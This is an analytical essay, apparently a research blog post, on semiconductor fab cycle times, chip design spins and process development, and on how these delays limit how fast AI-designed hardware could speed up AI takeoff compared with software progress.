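Better equipment hasn't made the wait shorter overall. Before EUV, fabs had to split the finest layers between two or more masks and repeat the printing and etching for each. ASML, which makes the EUV machines, expected them to cut at least a month from a 7-nanometre process. But chipmakers then designed processes with more fine layers, just as better design tools have led to more ambitious chips. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC's 3-nanometre process needs about 30 to 35 EUV exposures per wafer, and the long cycle time turned a production delay of three or four months into a shipment delay of about six.

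### Why wafers spend most of their time waiting

Wafers spend most of the fab cycle time waiting. A doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), analysed records from a wafer fab and found that half of the products spent over 70% of their time waiting. If waiting took up 70% of a 120-day process, the wafers would be in a machine for about 36 days.

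The queues exist because the machines are expensive and owners want to keep them busy. Machines also break down, and wafers return to the same kinds of machine dozens of times, so work arrives unevenly. A textbook approximation for one machine is

*t*(wait) ÷ *t*(process) = *V* × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of time the machine is busy and *V* measures how irregular the arrivals and processing times are. If *V* is 1, a machine that is busy 50% of the time makes wafers wait as long as it takes to process them. At 90%, they wait nine times as long.

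Reducing *u* from 90% to 80% would cut the total time at that machine from 10 times the processing time to 5, and reduce its output by about a ninth. Real fabs have several machines of each type, which shortens the queues, but the trade-off is the same. An ASML manager told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab with very low utilisation can run at "raw processing times". A company that cared enough about speed could therefore get much faster rounds today by paying for machines that often stand idle.

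Better scheduling could shorten the queues without reducing output. Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, trained an AI to choose which wafers each machine should take next. Whenever a machine became free, the AI scored the wafers waiting for that machine, sometimes thousands of them. Training rewarded the AI for keeping machines busy and wafers moving, and penalized it for waits that would let wafers corrode.

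The AI consistently raised throughput and utilisation in detailed simulations of real factory scenarios. To see what that could do for cycle time, we can use Little's law:

*t*(fab) = wafers in the fab ÷ wafers finished per day

If an AI raised output by 5% and the fab held the same number of wafers, cycle time would fall by just under 5%. But the owner might prefer to start more wafers and keep the old cycle time.

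### Priority lots and single-wafer processing

Wafers usually travel through the fab in lots of 25. A fab can give an urgent lot, called a hot lot, priority at every machine. SemiMedia's *TSMC shortens lead time for automotive chips* (2021) reports that TSMC's "super hot runs" shorten the production cycle by up to 50%, which would save up to 60 days on the 120-day process. This works well for prototypes, which need few wafers, but each hot lot makes other lots wait longer, so a fab can't speed up all its production this way.

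Even in a hot lot, each wafer has to wait for the others. Leachman explains that a scanner may need only one minute per wafer, but a lot can still take 45 minutes because no wafer leaves until all of them are done. If exposures take 25 of those minutes and loading and setup take 20, a lot of five wafers would take 25 minutes, with five for exposures and the same 20 for loading and setup.

Furnaces and cleaning baths add a further delay because many of them treat several lots together, so a lot that arrives early has to wait for the batch to fill. Single-wafer processing replaces these machines with ones that treat wafers one at a time. Ishimaru's slides show simulated reductions in cycle time of 40% and 60% from a paper published in 2000 by A. Koike, apparently the same Koike who now runs Rapidus.

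Rapidus has built its whole fab around single-wafer machines. It says this will cut the 120 days to 50 for ordinary production and to 15 for hot lots. If processing takes 36 of the 120 days, Rapidus could reach 50 days by cutting most of the time wafers spend waiting. To reach 15, it would also have to shorten the processing itself, for example by using smaller lots.

The closest thing to an achieved time comes from Rapidus, which started its first lot on 16 June 2025 and had results from working transistors by 10 July, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025*. The article gives the time as 12 days, but the dates are 24 days apart. Test transistors need only some of the layers in a full chip, so this quick result doesn't show that Rapidus could finish a processor in 15 days.

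However, Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* notes that some single-wafer machines have lower throughput than batch machines, which makes production more expensive and could lengthen cycle times. These drawbacks would matter less for a prototype than for a run of a million chips.

### Held wafers and maskless writing

A company can prepare for a metal-only respin by holding back some wafers after the fab has made the transistors. If testing reveals a fault that new wiring can fix, the fab makes new wiring masks and finishes the held wafers. EmbeddedRelated describes how the chipmaker Pericom used such a "wafer bank" to make different chips from the same part-finished wafers, which it could complete in as little as five weeks.

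Each wiring layer needs at least two masks, one for the wires and one for the connections to the layer below. A chip with 15 wiring layers has about 30 masks left after the transistors. At 1.5 days per mask, finishing a held wafer would take 45 days instead of the full 120. A hot lot might take about 23 days.

Holding wafers is cheap compared with a delay. Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the price of a finished wafer on an advanced process at $20,000 to $30,000. Ten held wafers would therefore cost at most about $300,000, compared with $25 million or more for one month's delay in the earlier examples.

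Maskless writing would also remove the wait for masks. An electron beam draws the pattern directly on the wafer, so designers can change the design without buying anything new. But this is slow. A scanner prints a chip by shrinking the mask's pattern to a quarter of its width, so drawing the largest possible chip directly means drawing the same pattern at a smaller size. If the writing time depends on the amount of detail, a machine that needs 10 hours for a mask would also need about 10 hours for one layer of one chip. For a wafer with 60 such chips, a single layer would take about 25 days.

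The method makes more sense for a few prototypes with small changes. If a repair altered six wiring layers, the machine could draw them on one chip in about two and a half days, compared with 11 days to make new masks. Saving just over a week is useful, but avoiding the price of the masks could be more important. A company that would otherwise have paid for only one version of a circuit might try several on one wafer. It would still have to make masks for production, and the beam-written prototype wouldn't reveal problems with printing from those masks.

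### How short could a round become?

Processing a wafer would still take time even if it never had to queue. An advanced process has 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to Semiconductor Engineering, and up to 1,400, according to the trade association. Rapidus's 15 days would allow about 22 minutes per step for 1,000 steps and 15 minutes for 1,400, including the time to move the wafer between machines. Some steps take much longer. Atomic layer deposition, for example, is slow because it builds a film roughly one layer of atoms at a time.

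Fifteen days therefore looks close to the minimum for today's processes. If the first masks took three days, packaging took a week and basic bring-up took another week, a whole round would last about a month. That would be five to seven times faster than a typical round now, but it assumes an uncrowded fab and mask shop, and no mistakes.

An AI might lower this minimum by inventing a process with fewer steps. EUV lithography, for example, removed steps by replacing several exposures with one. But developing a new process takes far longer than making a chip on an existing one.

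### Developing a new process

A company that designs a chip for an established process gets a process design kit, which contains the foundry's design rules and transistor models. For a new process, the foundry first has to learn how to make the transistors reliably, and the design kit keeps changing in the meantime.

Engineers learn through many physical rounds. They run wafers full of test circuits, measure which ones fail, and cut some open to look for the cause under an electron microscope. Then they change the recipe and run more wafers. Each step must be extremely reliable because small losses multiply. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in 1,000, only 37% of the chips would survive. For 90% to survive, each step could ruin only about one in 10,000.

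Futurum says foundries used to reach commercial yields three to six months after a tape-out, but now need about a year on advanced processes. With a cycle time of 120 days, a year allows only three full rounds in a row. A 50-day cycle would allow seven, and a 15-day cycle would allow 24. Engineers can learn more often than once a cycle, because they start new wafers all the time and test short sequences of steps separately. But a fault that appears only in finished chips still takes a full cycle to find, and another to check the fix.

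Experience makes a large difference. Clarke wrote in *TSMC opens up 2nm wafer fab, races to mass production* (March 2025) that TSMC's 2-nanometre yields had reportedly reached 60 to 70%, while Samsung had struggled to reach commercial yields at 3 and 2 nanometres. Both companies work with the same physics, so much of the gap probably comes from what their engineers know. An AI that learned faster than Samsung's engineers might narrow that gap sooner, but TSMC acquired its knowledge by running many wafers.

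Rapidus's experience shows that a written recipe isn't enough to transfer a chip process. Its process is derived from one that IBM announced in 2021. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports that Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's research site in New York to learn the process, and that about 80 of them later went to the Japanese fab to transfer and tune it.

Shilov (2026) reported in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that Rapidus was having trouble combining transistors into SRAM cells sixteen months after its first transistors worked. SRAM is the fast memory inside a processor, usually with six transistors per bit. A chip can contain hundreds of millions of SRAM bits, so transistors that work most of the time aren't nearly reliable enough.

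In December 2026, Rapidus postponed volume production of its high-performance AI chips from the second half of fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2028 or later. 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, says that customers had asked for more performance, which required major changes to the design kit. The memory cells were also improving too slowly. Production of standard chips is still due to begin on time. A short cycle time can speed up each round of learning, but it doesn't determine how many rounds a new process needs.

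### Why engineers can't simulate the whole process

Faults often come from the way steps affect each other. Suppose a machine deposits a film slightly too thick. The film passes inspection, but 300 steps later an etching machine stops just short of the wire underneath, and the connection fails in some chips. A process with 1,000 steps has about 500,000 pairs of steps that could interact, and some faults involve three or more steps.

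Most of these pairs don't matter, and an AI that understood the chemistry could rule out many of them. The harder problem is that a simulation needs data on the state of the actual machines. Two etching machines of the same model can behave differently because residue has built up on their walls or a part has begun to wear. An AI can't derive such differences from the laws of physics alone, but it can learn about them from sensors and measurements.

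Engineers simulate parts of the process. A virtual process model starts with a blank wafer and applies each deposition and etching step in order to build a three-dimensional picture of the structure. Engineers can vary the thickness of a film across thousands of virtual wafers and see when two wires would touch. This lets them reject bad recipes without running them on real wafers. But they have to fit the model to pictures of real wafers, and it can't predict contamination or chemical effects that nobody has included.

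AI could also help engineers learn more from each wafer. A batch furnace gives every wafer the same treatment, whereas single-wafer machines can treat each of the 25 wafers in a lot differently. Rapidus (2025) says that its engineers can adjust the process on one wafer and check the result before treating the rest. According to Ishimaru's slides, this approach will produce 100 times as much data as usual, and Rapidus plans to use AI models to search that data for the causes of low yield.

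This is a good example of the parallel testing that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from a superhuman thinker. But with 25 wafers, engineers can try 25 settings of one control, or only five settings each of two controls if they want every combination. An AI would have to choose the most informative combinations instead of trying them all.

Rapidus hopes to use these methods to cut the time to commercial yield back to three to six months. Its trouble with memory cells shows that it hasn't yet done so. This is a weak test of what AI can do, though, because the company is new, its process is unfamiliar, and its fab has never produced chips in volume.

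### How engineers test years of ageing in weeks

A chip that works today may fail in three years as currents slowly move metal atoms along its wires or its insulating layers break down. Engineers can't wait three years to find out, so they run samples at high temperature, where most of these processes go faster. The usual formula for the speed-up is

*A* = e^[(*E* ÷ *k*) × (1 ÷ *T*(use) − 1 ÷ *T*(test))]

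where *E* is the activation energy, which describes how strongly a kind of failure depends on temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvins. With a commonly assumed *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C. A test of 1,000 hours then represents nearly nine years of use.

The answer depends heavily on *E*. If the true value of *E* is 0.5, the same test represents only about two and a half years. Engineers can look up *E* for well-known kinds of failure, but for a new material they have to measure it by ageing samples at several temperatures. The samples at the lowest temperature take the longest and are the most informative about normal use.

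AI chips are harder to test because they already run hot. For a chip that normally runs at 85 °C, 1,000 hours at 125 °C represents only about 13 months of normal use. Engineers can speed up the test by raising the temperature or the voltage, but if they raise either too much, the chips may fail in ways that would never occur in a data centre, such as a package material softening.

Testing more chips can make up for a shorter test only with some kinds of failure. If failures strike at random, 1,000 chips tested for 100 hours reveal about as much as 100 chips tested for 1,000 hours. But if the chips wear out gradually, all 1,000 may show no sign of wear after 100 hours and still fail a year later.

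Some other tests count operations instead of hours. TSMC reports that a new kind of memory qualified for cars in 2025 with a failure rate below one chip in a million after a million cycles. At 1,000 cycles per second, a million cycles take under 17 minutes. A faster test machine could shorten a test like this one, but not an ageing test, which has to wait for chemical changes inside the chip.

On an established process, ageing tests need not delay a new design much, because the foundry has already tested the transistors and wires. The company can test the finished product while its engineers write software for it. On a new process, a bad result after 1,000 hours of testing can force the foundry to change a material, make new wafers and start the test again. With a 50-day fab cycle, each attempt takes at least three months.

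## How much could AI speed up successive generations of chips?

A simple formula gives the time from the start of a chip's design to volume production:

*T* = *D* + *S* × (*M* + *B*) + *Q*

*D* is the time for design and verification, *S* is the number of spins, *M* is the time to manufacture and package one version, *B* is the time for bring-up and fixes, and *Q* is the time for qualification and production ramp-up.

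Suppose *D* is 12 months, *S* is 2, *M* is 4 months, *B* is 2 months and *Q* is 6 months. The chip then takes 30 months. An AI that did all the design and verification instantly would cut that to 18 months. If its first silicon could also go straight to production, the chip would take 12 months, a speedup of only 2.5 times.

### Which stage takes the most time?

The durations given earlier suggest somewhat higher values for a leading AI chip. For *D*, 18 months is the fast end of Futurum's range from concept to tape-out. Two spins is ordinary. Manufacture and packaging take about six months. Two months for bring-up lies between Microsoft's few days and the three months OpenAI had spent on Jalapeño by August. *Q* is the least certain value, because companies rarely say how long production takes to grow, but six months is plausible. The total is

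18 + 2 × (6 + 2) + 6 = 40 months

This is close to the 41 months for Jalapeño, counted from hiring the team to the end of 2027.

| What an AI changes | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 months | none |
| Design and verification take no time | 22 months | 1.8 times |
| Each round of manufacture and bring-up takes one month | 26 months | 1.5 times |
| First silicon goes to production | 32 months | 1.25 times |
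| Qualification and ramp take no time | 34 months | 1.2 times |
| Instant design, one spin | 14 months | 2.9 times |
| Instant design, two spins, one-month rounds | 8 months | 5 times |
| Instant design, one spin, one-month round | 7 months | 5.7 times |

At first, speeding up design and verification saves the most time. Once an AI has eliminated the time they take, 22 months remain, and the two rounds of manufacture and bring-up take 16 of them.

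First-pass success saves eight months when a round takes eight months. If a round takes only a month, which is about the minimum for today's processes, a respin adds only a month, so a company with a very fast factory would have little reason to care whether its first silicon was perfect. Even with today's factories, the table probably overstates the value of first-pass success, because some respins change only the wiring. If such a respin reuses held wafers and takes two and a half months less, avoiding it saves five and a half months instead of eight.

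OpenAI has already shortened the design stage. Jalapeño took nine months from first RTL to tape-out despite its size. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) describes the chip as reticle-sized, about the largest a factory can print in one exposure. If *D* were only those nine months, the total would be 31 months, and cutting *D* to zero would make the project only 1.4 times as fast.

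### Why a 5% success rate doesn't mean twenty spins

With the values above, a chip that needed twenty spins would take 184 months, or more than 15 years, to reach volume production. Real chips need far fewer spins, because each respin fixes known faults.

Suppose the first silicon has an average of *m* serious faults, which are independent of each other, and a share *f* of them survives each respin. The average number of spins is

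1 + (1 − e^(−*m*)) + (1 − e^(−*mf*)) + (1 − e^(−*mf*²)) + …

where each bracket is the chance that the project needs yet another spin. A 5% success rate corresponds to an *m* of 3. If engineers find and fix 85% of the remaining faults each time, *f* is 0.15, and the average is

1 + 0.95 + 0.36 + 0.07 + 0.01 ≈ 2.4 spins

That fits the earlier estimate of between two and three. The formula is slightly optimistic, because repairs can introduce new faults and one fault can hide another.

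An AI that raised first-pass success from 5% to 95% would reduce the average number of spins from 2.4 to about 1.1. At eight months per spin, that saves about 11 months. An AI that did not improve the first silicon but found 95% of its faults in the laboratory would reduce the average only to 2.1 spins, saving about two months. Better debugging saves much less time than better design because almost every project would still need a second spin.

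### Delay and the number of designs

Companies don't wait for one chip to reach customers before they start the next. If a company starts a new design every year and each takes 40 months, customers wait 40 months for the first chip but then get a new one every year. In general,

designs finished per year = designs in progress × 12 ÷ *T*

with *T* in months. An AI that could work on 100 chips at once, with instant design and two spins each, would finish about 55 a year. The first would still arrive after 22 months.

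A third quantity is how soon engineers can apply lessons from one chip to the design of another. They have the main results from first silicon after *D* + *M* + *B*, which is 26 months with the values above and would be eight months with instant design. An AI could therefore learn from silicon more than three times as often, even though each product would reach customers less than twice as fast. The faster learning might be the larger benefit, because it applies to every later generation.

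Making many designs at once brings limited gains. If the performance of competing designs varies with a standard deviation of 10%, the best of ten will on average be about 15% better than a typical one, and the best of a hundred about 25% better. Simulation could also eliminate most of the weaker designs before anybody paid for masks. If all the designs rely on the same wrong assumption about how a package bends, they will all have the same fault.

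Cost would not be much of an obstacle for the largest companies. A hundred mask sets at $30 million each would cost $3 billion. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026, 200 times as much.

A harder limit is that much of the improvement between chips comes from manufacturing. When Dean forecast that Nvidia's Rubin chip would be about 2.4 times as fast as its predecessor, he attributed a factor of 1.2 to a larger chip, 1.7 to a newer TSMC process and only 1.1 to everything else. A better designer might improve on that 1.1, especially by specialising. Jalapeño does more work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell, which suggests this is possible, although some of its lead comes from a newer process and newer memory. But an AI that produced new designs every few months on the same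 process would soon use up the easiest gains, and developing a new process takes many more rounds in the factory than *S* allows for.

Engineers also keep improving existing chips' performance by writing better software for them, as OpenAI's did for Jalapeño. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the total capacity of the world's AI chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Better software could account for the remaining factor of 1.8, but so could chips better suited to running agents.

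### Forethought's three feedback loops

All these delays matter for takeoff speed, or how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, describes three feedback loops in which AI could speed up its own development by writing better AI software, designing better chips, or (with robots) building more chips. Forethought gives rough odds that each loop would make progress faster and faster once AI did all the relevant work.

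| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration alone | Chance combined with the loops above | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new AI | 50% | | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to print chips | 65% | 75% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | 80% | 90% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

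The odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. They depend on whether a doubling of research effort produces more than one doubling of results. For chips, the historical record looks very favourable, since each doubling of all research inputs has produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. Forethought expects fewer doublings, but still more than one, if only the thinking doubles and the laboratories and equipment don't.

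A feedback loop between AI and chips can start slowly and still accelerate. Suppose new chips arrive 22 months after each improvement in AI, and each generation is 2.4 times as good as the last. Chips then improve by a factor of 1.6 a year. If better AI researchers made each generation ten times as good as the last, chips would improve by a factor of 3.5 a year with the same delay. The time it takes to produce a chip therefore puts no fixed limit on the rate of progress, but it does delay the benefit of a better design by a year or two.

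In an appendix, Forethought says that factories can often start printing new designs without delay. That is a fair contrast with a new lithography machine, which has to be built and installed first. But a factory that starts at once still takes months to make the chip, which may then need a respin. With instant design and today's factories, the total wait is 14 months with one spin and 22 with two, which is at the long end of "many months".

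Forethought expects AI to shorten the delays as it improves, and suggests that computing capacity might eventually double in about a day. Its evidence is that fruit flies, which contain small brains, can double their numbers in days. Forethought acknowledges that this doesn't show machines could make general-purpose chips that quickly. Fifteen days in the fab already looks close to the minimum for present processes, so making chips in one day would require a completely different process.

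Forethought also expects AI to automate chip research later than software research. Chipmaking experts pass on much of their knowledge in person, so AI has less of it to train on, and testing ideas requires physical experiments. Rapidus's difficulty in transferring IBM's process to Japan fits this argument well.

### Could AI build more chip factories?

In a LessWrong post, an engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung chip factory in the US estimates how AI would affect the third loop. The engineer concludes that if an AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, chip production would grow only 20–30% faster over the next two or three years. For advanced chips, annual growth would rise from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2%. After three years, the world would have about 8–11% more capacity than it would without the AI.

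The engineer argues that office work isn't what holds factories back. A leading factory takes two to four years to build. A lithography machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation. Engineers then spend one to two years running wafers to raise the yield. The engineer doubts that humanoid robots would help much either, since advanced factories already run automatically except for maintenance and repair.

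The engineer is 70–80% confident about which bottlenecks exist, but calls the growth figure a guess. The post is also inconsistent about a key number, ASML's output of EUV machines, which it puts at about 65 a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is probably the intended one, because the engineer would count an increase to more than 200 a year as a breakthrough, and 65 a quarter is already 260 a year.

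The estimate is useful mainly as the judgement of an engineer who works on yield. It covers total factory output, and the engineer deliberately excludes better chip designs and better software. It also doesn't cover an AI that could invent a different way of printing chips, which the engineer says would be a reason to reconsider.

Even if it is right, the supply of AI chips can grow much faster than the factories do, because factories can shift capacity to them from phones and other products. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. He therefore expected AI chip output to grow 1.65-fold a year through 2027, limited by packaging and memory. After that, he thought a shortage of wafers would slow growth to about 1.25-fold a year. The engineer's bottlenecks would then matter much more.

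### What forecasters assume about hardware

Some models of AI takeoff include chip research directly. Tom Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, multiplies software efficiency, computing per dollar and spending to get "effective compute". In the model, AI gradually automates software and hardware research, which raises software efficiency and computing per dollar. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, also includes hardware research, and adds costs for expanding computing capacity quickly. But according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), neither model's designers claim that it deals well with the period after AI has fully automated AI research.

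The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote AI 2027, models how long it would take to get from an AI that can replace a company's programmers to superintelligence. The model includes growth in the supply of computing but leaves out the automation of chip research and production. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusts for this by hand. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. Hardware and general economic automation were one of his two main reasons, and the more important one for the three-year figure.

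That pattern fits the time it takes to make a chip. Even a chip designed instantly would arrive too late to affect a one-year takeoff, but it could matter a great deal in a three-year one.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Brendan Halstead argues that including hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". He randomly assigns each simulated takeoff a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no limit. The two-year limit is hard to justify from chips alone, because a design that needs two spins would arrive only two months before the limit. Five years seems much more reasonable, since it allows time for two generations of AI-designed chips and perhaps some new factories.

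The AI 2027 scenario relied very little on AI-designed chips. In its compute forecast, Dean expected automated chip research to raise the efficiency of the average new chip in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of Nvidia's H100, a 9% improvement. He thought AI companies would direct most of their automated research elsewhere.

The group's newest forecast leaves even less time for new hardware. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI has already sped up progress at one leading company to 1.7 times its former rate. They expect an AI that could replace the company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A chip that an AI finished designing in December 2026 would reach volume production in about February 2028 if it worked the first time, or in October 2028 if it needed one respin. If AI can replace those researchers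 in 2027, its computing power will come from chips that people had mostly finished designing by 2026.

### Why software can escape the limit

An AI company can train a new model on the chips it already owns. It needs no masks or wafers, and if an idea fails, it can try another the same day. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far AI could advance this way if hardware never improved.

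It uses a toy model in which a single AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers and the one after takes 4.5, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress then keeps accelerating, and in the model it becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, physical limits would stop it before then.

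The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. Estimates of *r* are very uncertain. For image recognition, Forethought cites a median of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For AI software in general, it cites 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last.

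Software could still improve faster than chips if *r* is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, *r* is 0.7, the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Despite this slowdown, efficiency would double seven times in the first 22 months, a 128-fold improvement, before the first instantly designed chip with two spins reached volume production. By comparison, Dean forecast that Rubin would improve on the previous chip by about 2.4 times.

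Present growth rates also show how little of AI progress depends on better chips. Because effective compute is a product, the growth rates of its parts add up. Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, or twice a year. Dean's figures for chips correspond to 0.43 doublings a year from better chips and 0.72 from making more of them. That gives

2 + 0.43 + 0.72 = 3.15 doublings a year

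If AI made chip generations arrive 1.8 times as fast, with the same gain per generation, the total would rise by 11%, to about 3.5. Doubling the speed of software progress instead would raise it by 63%, to 5.15. The sources measure slightly different things, so these totals are rough, but the difference between the two effects is large.

Software progress also has delays. A better training method helps only after somebody has trained a new model with it, which takes about three months for the most advanced systems. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added this delay to their takeoff model in August 2026, which lowered its estimate of how likely very fast takeoffs are. A company could still complete seven such training runs in a row in the 22 months that a new chip takes.

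Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, so the existing supply of chips still limits them. In an online discussion of Davidson's model, a researcher who worked at OpenAI guessed that colleagues who worked 100 times as fast would make only about ten times as much progress. Better software can partly overcome this limit by reducing the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, as Forethought points out, but no one knows how much it would help.

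New chips would matter far more if software progress ran out early. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model, better research judgement alone made progress accelerate in only 38% of simulations, and in some of the others AI needed more computing power to reach superintelligence. The group's November forecast is much more bullish, but it is based mainly on how fast AI research is going now, which is less informative about when software gains will run out.

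Forethought considers several outcomes plausible. In one, software improves more than a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to make chips and build factories much faster. In another, software progress slows after a thousandfold improvement. AI would then be far more capable than today, but further progress would have to wait for new chips and factories, which would at first take about as long as they do now.
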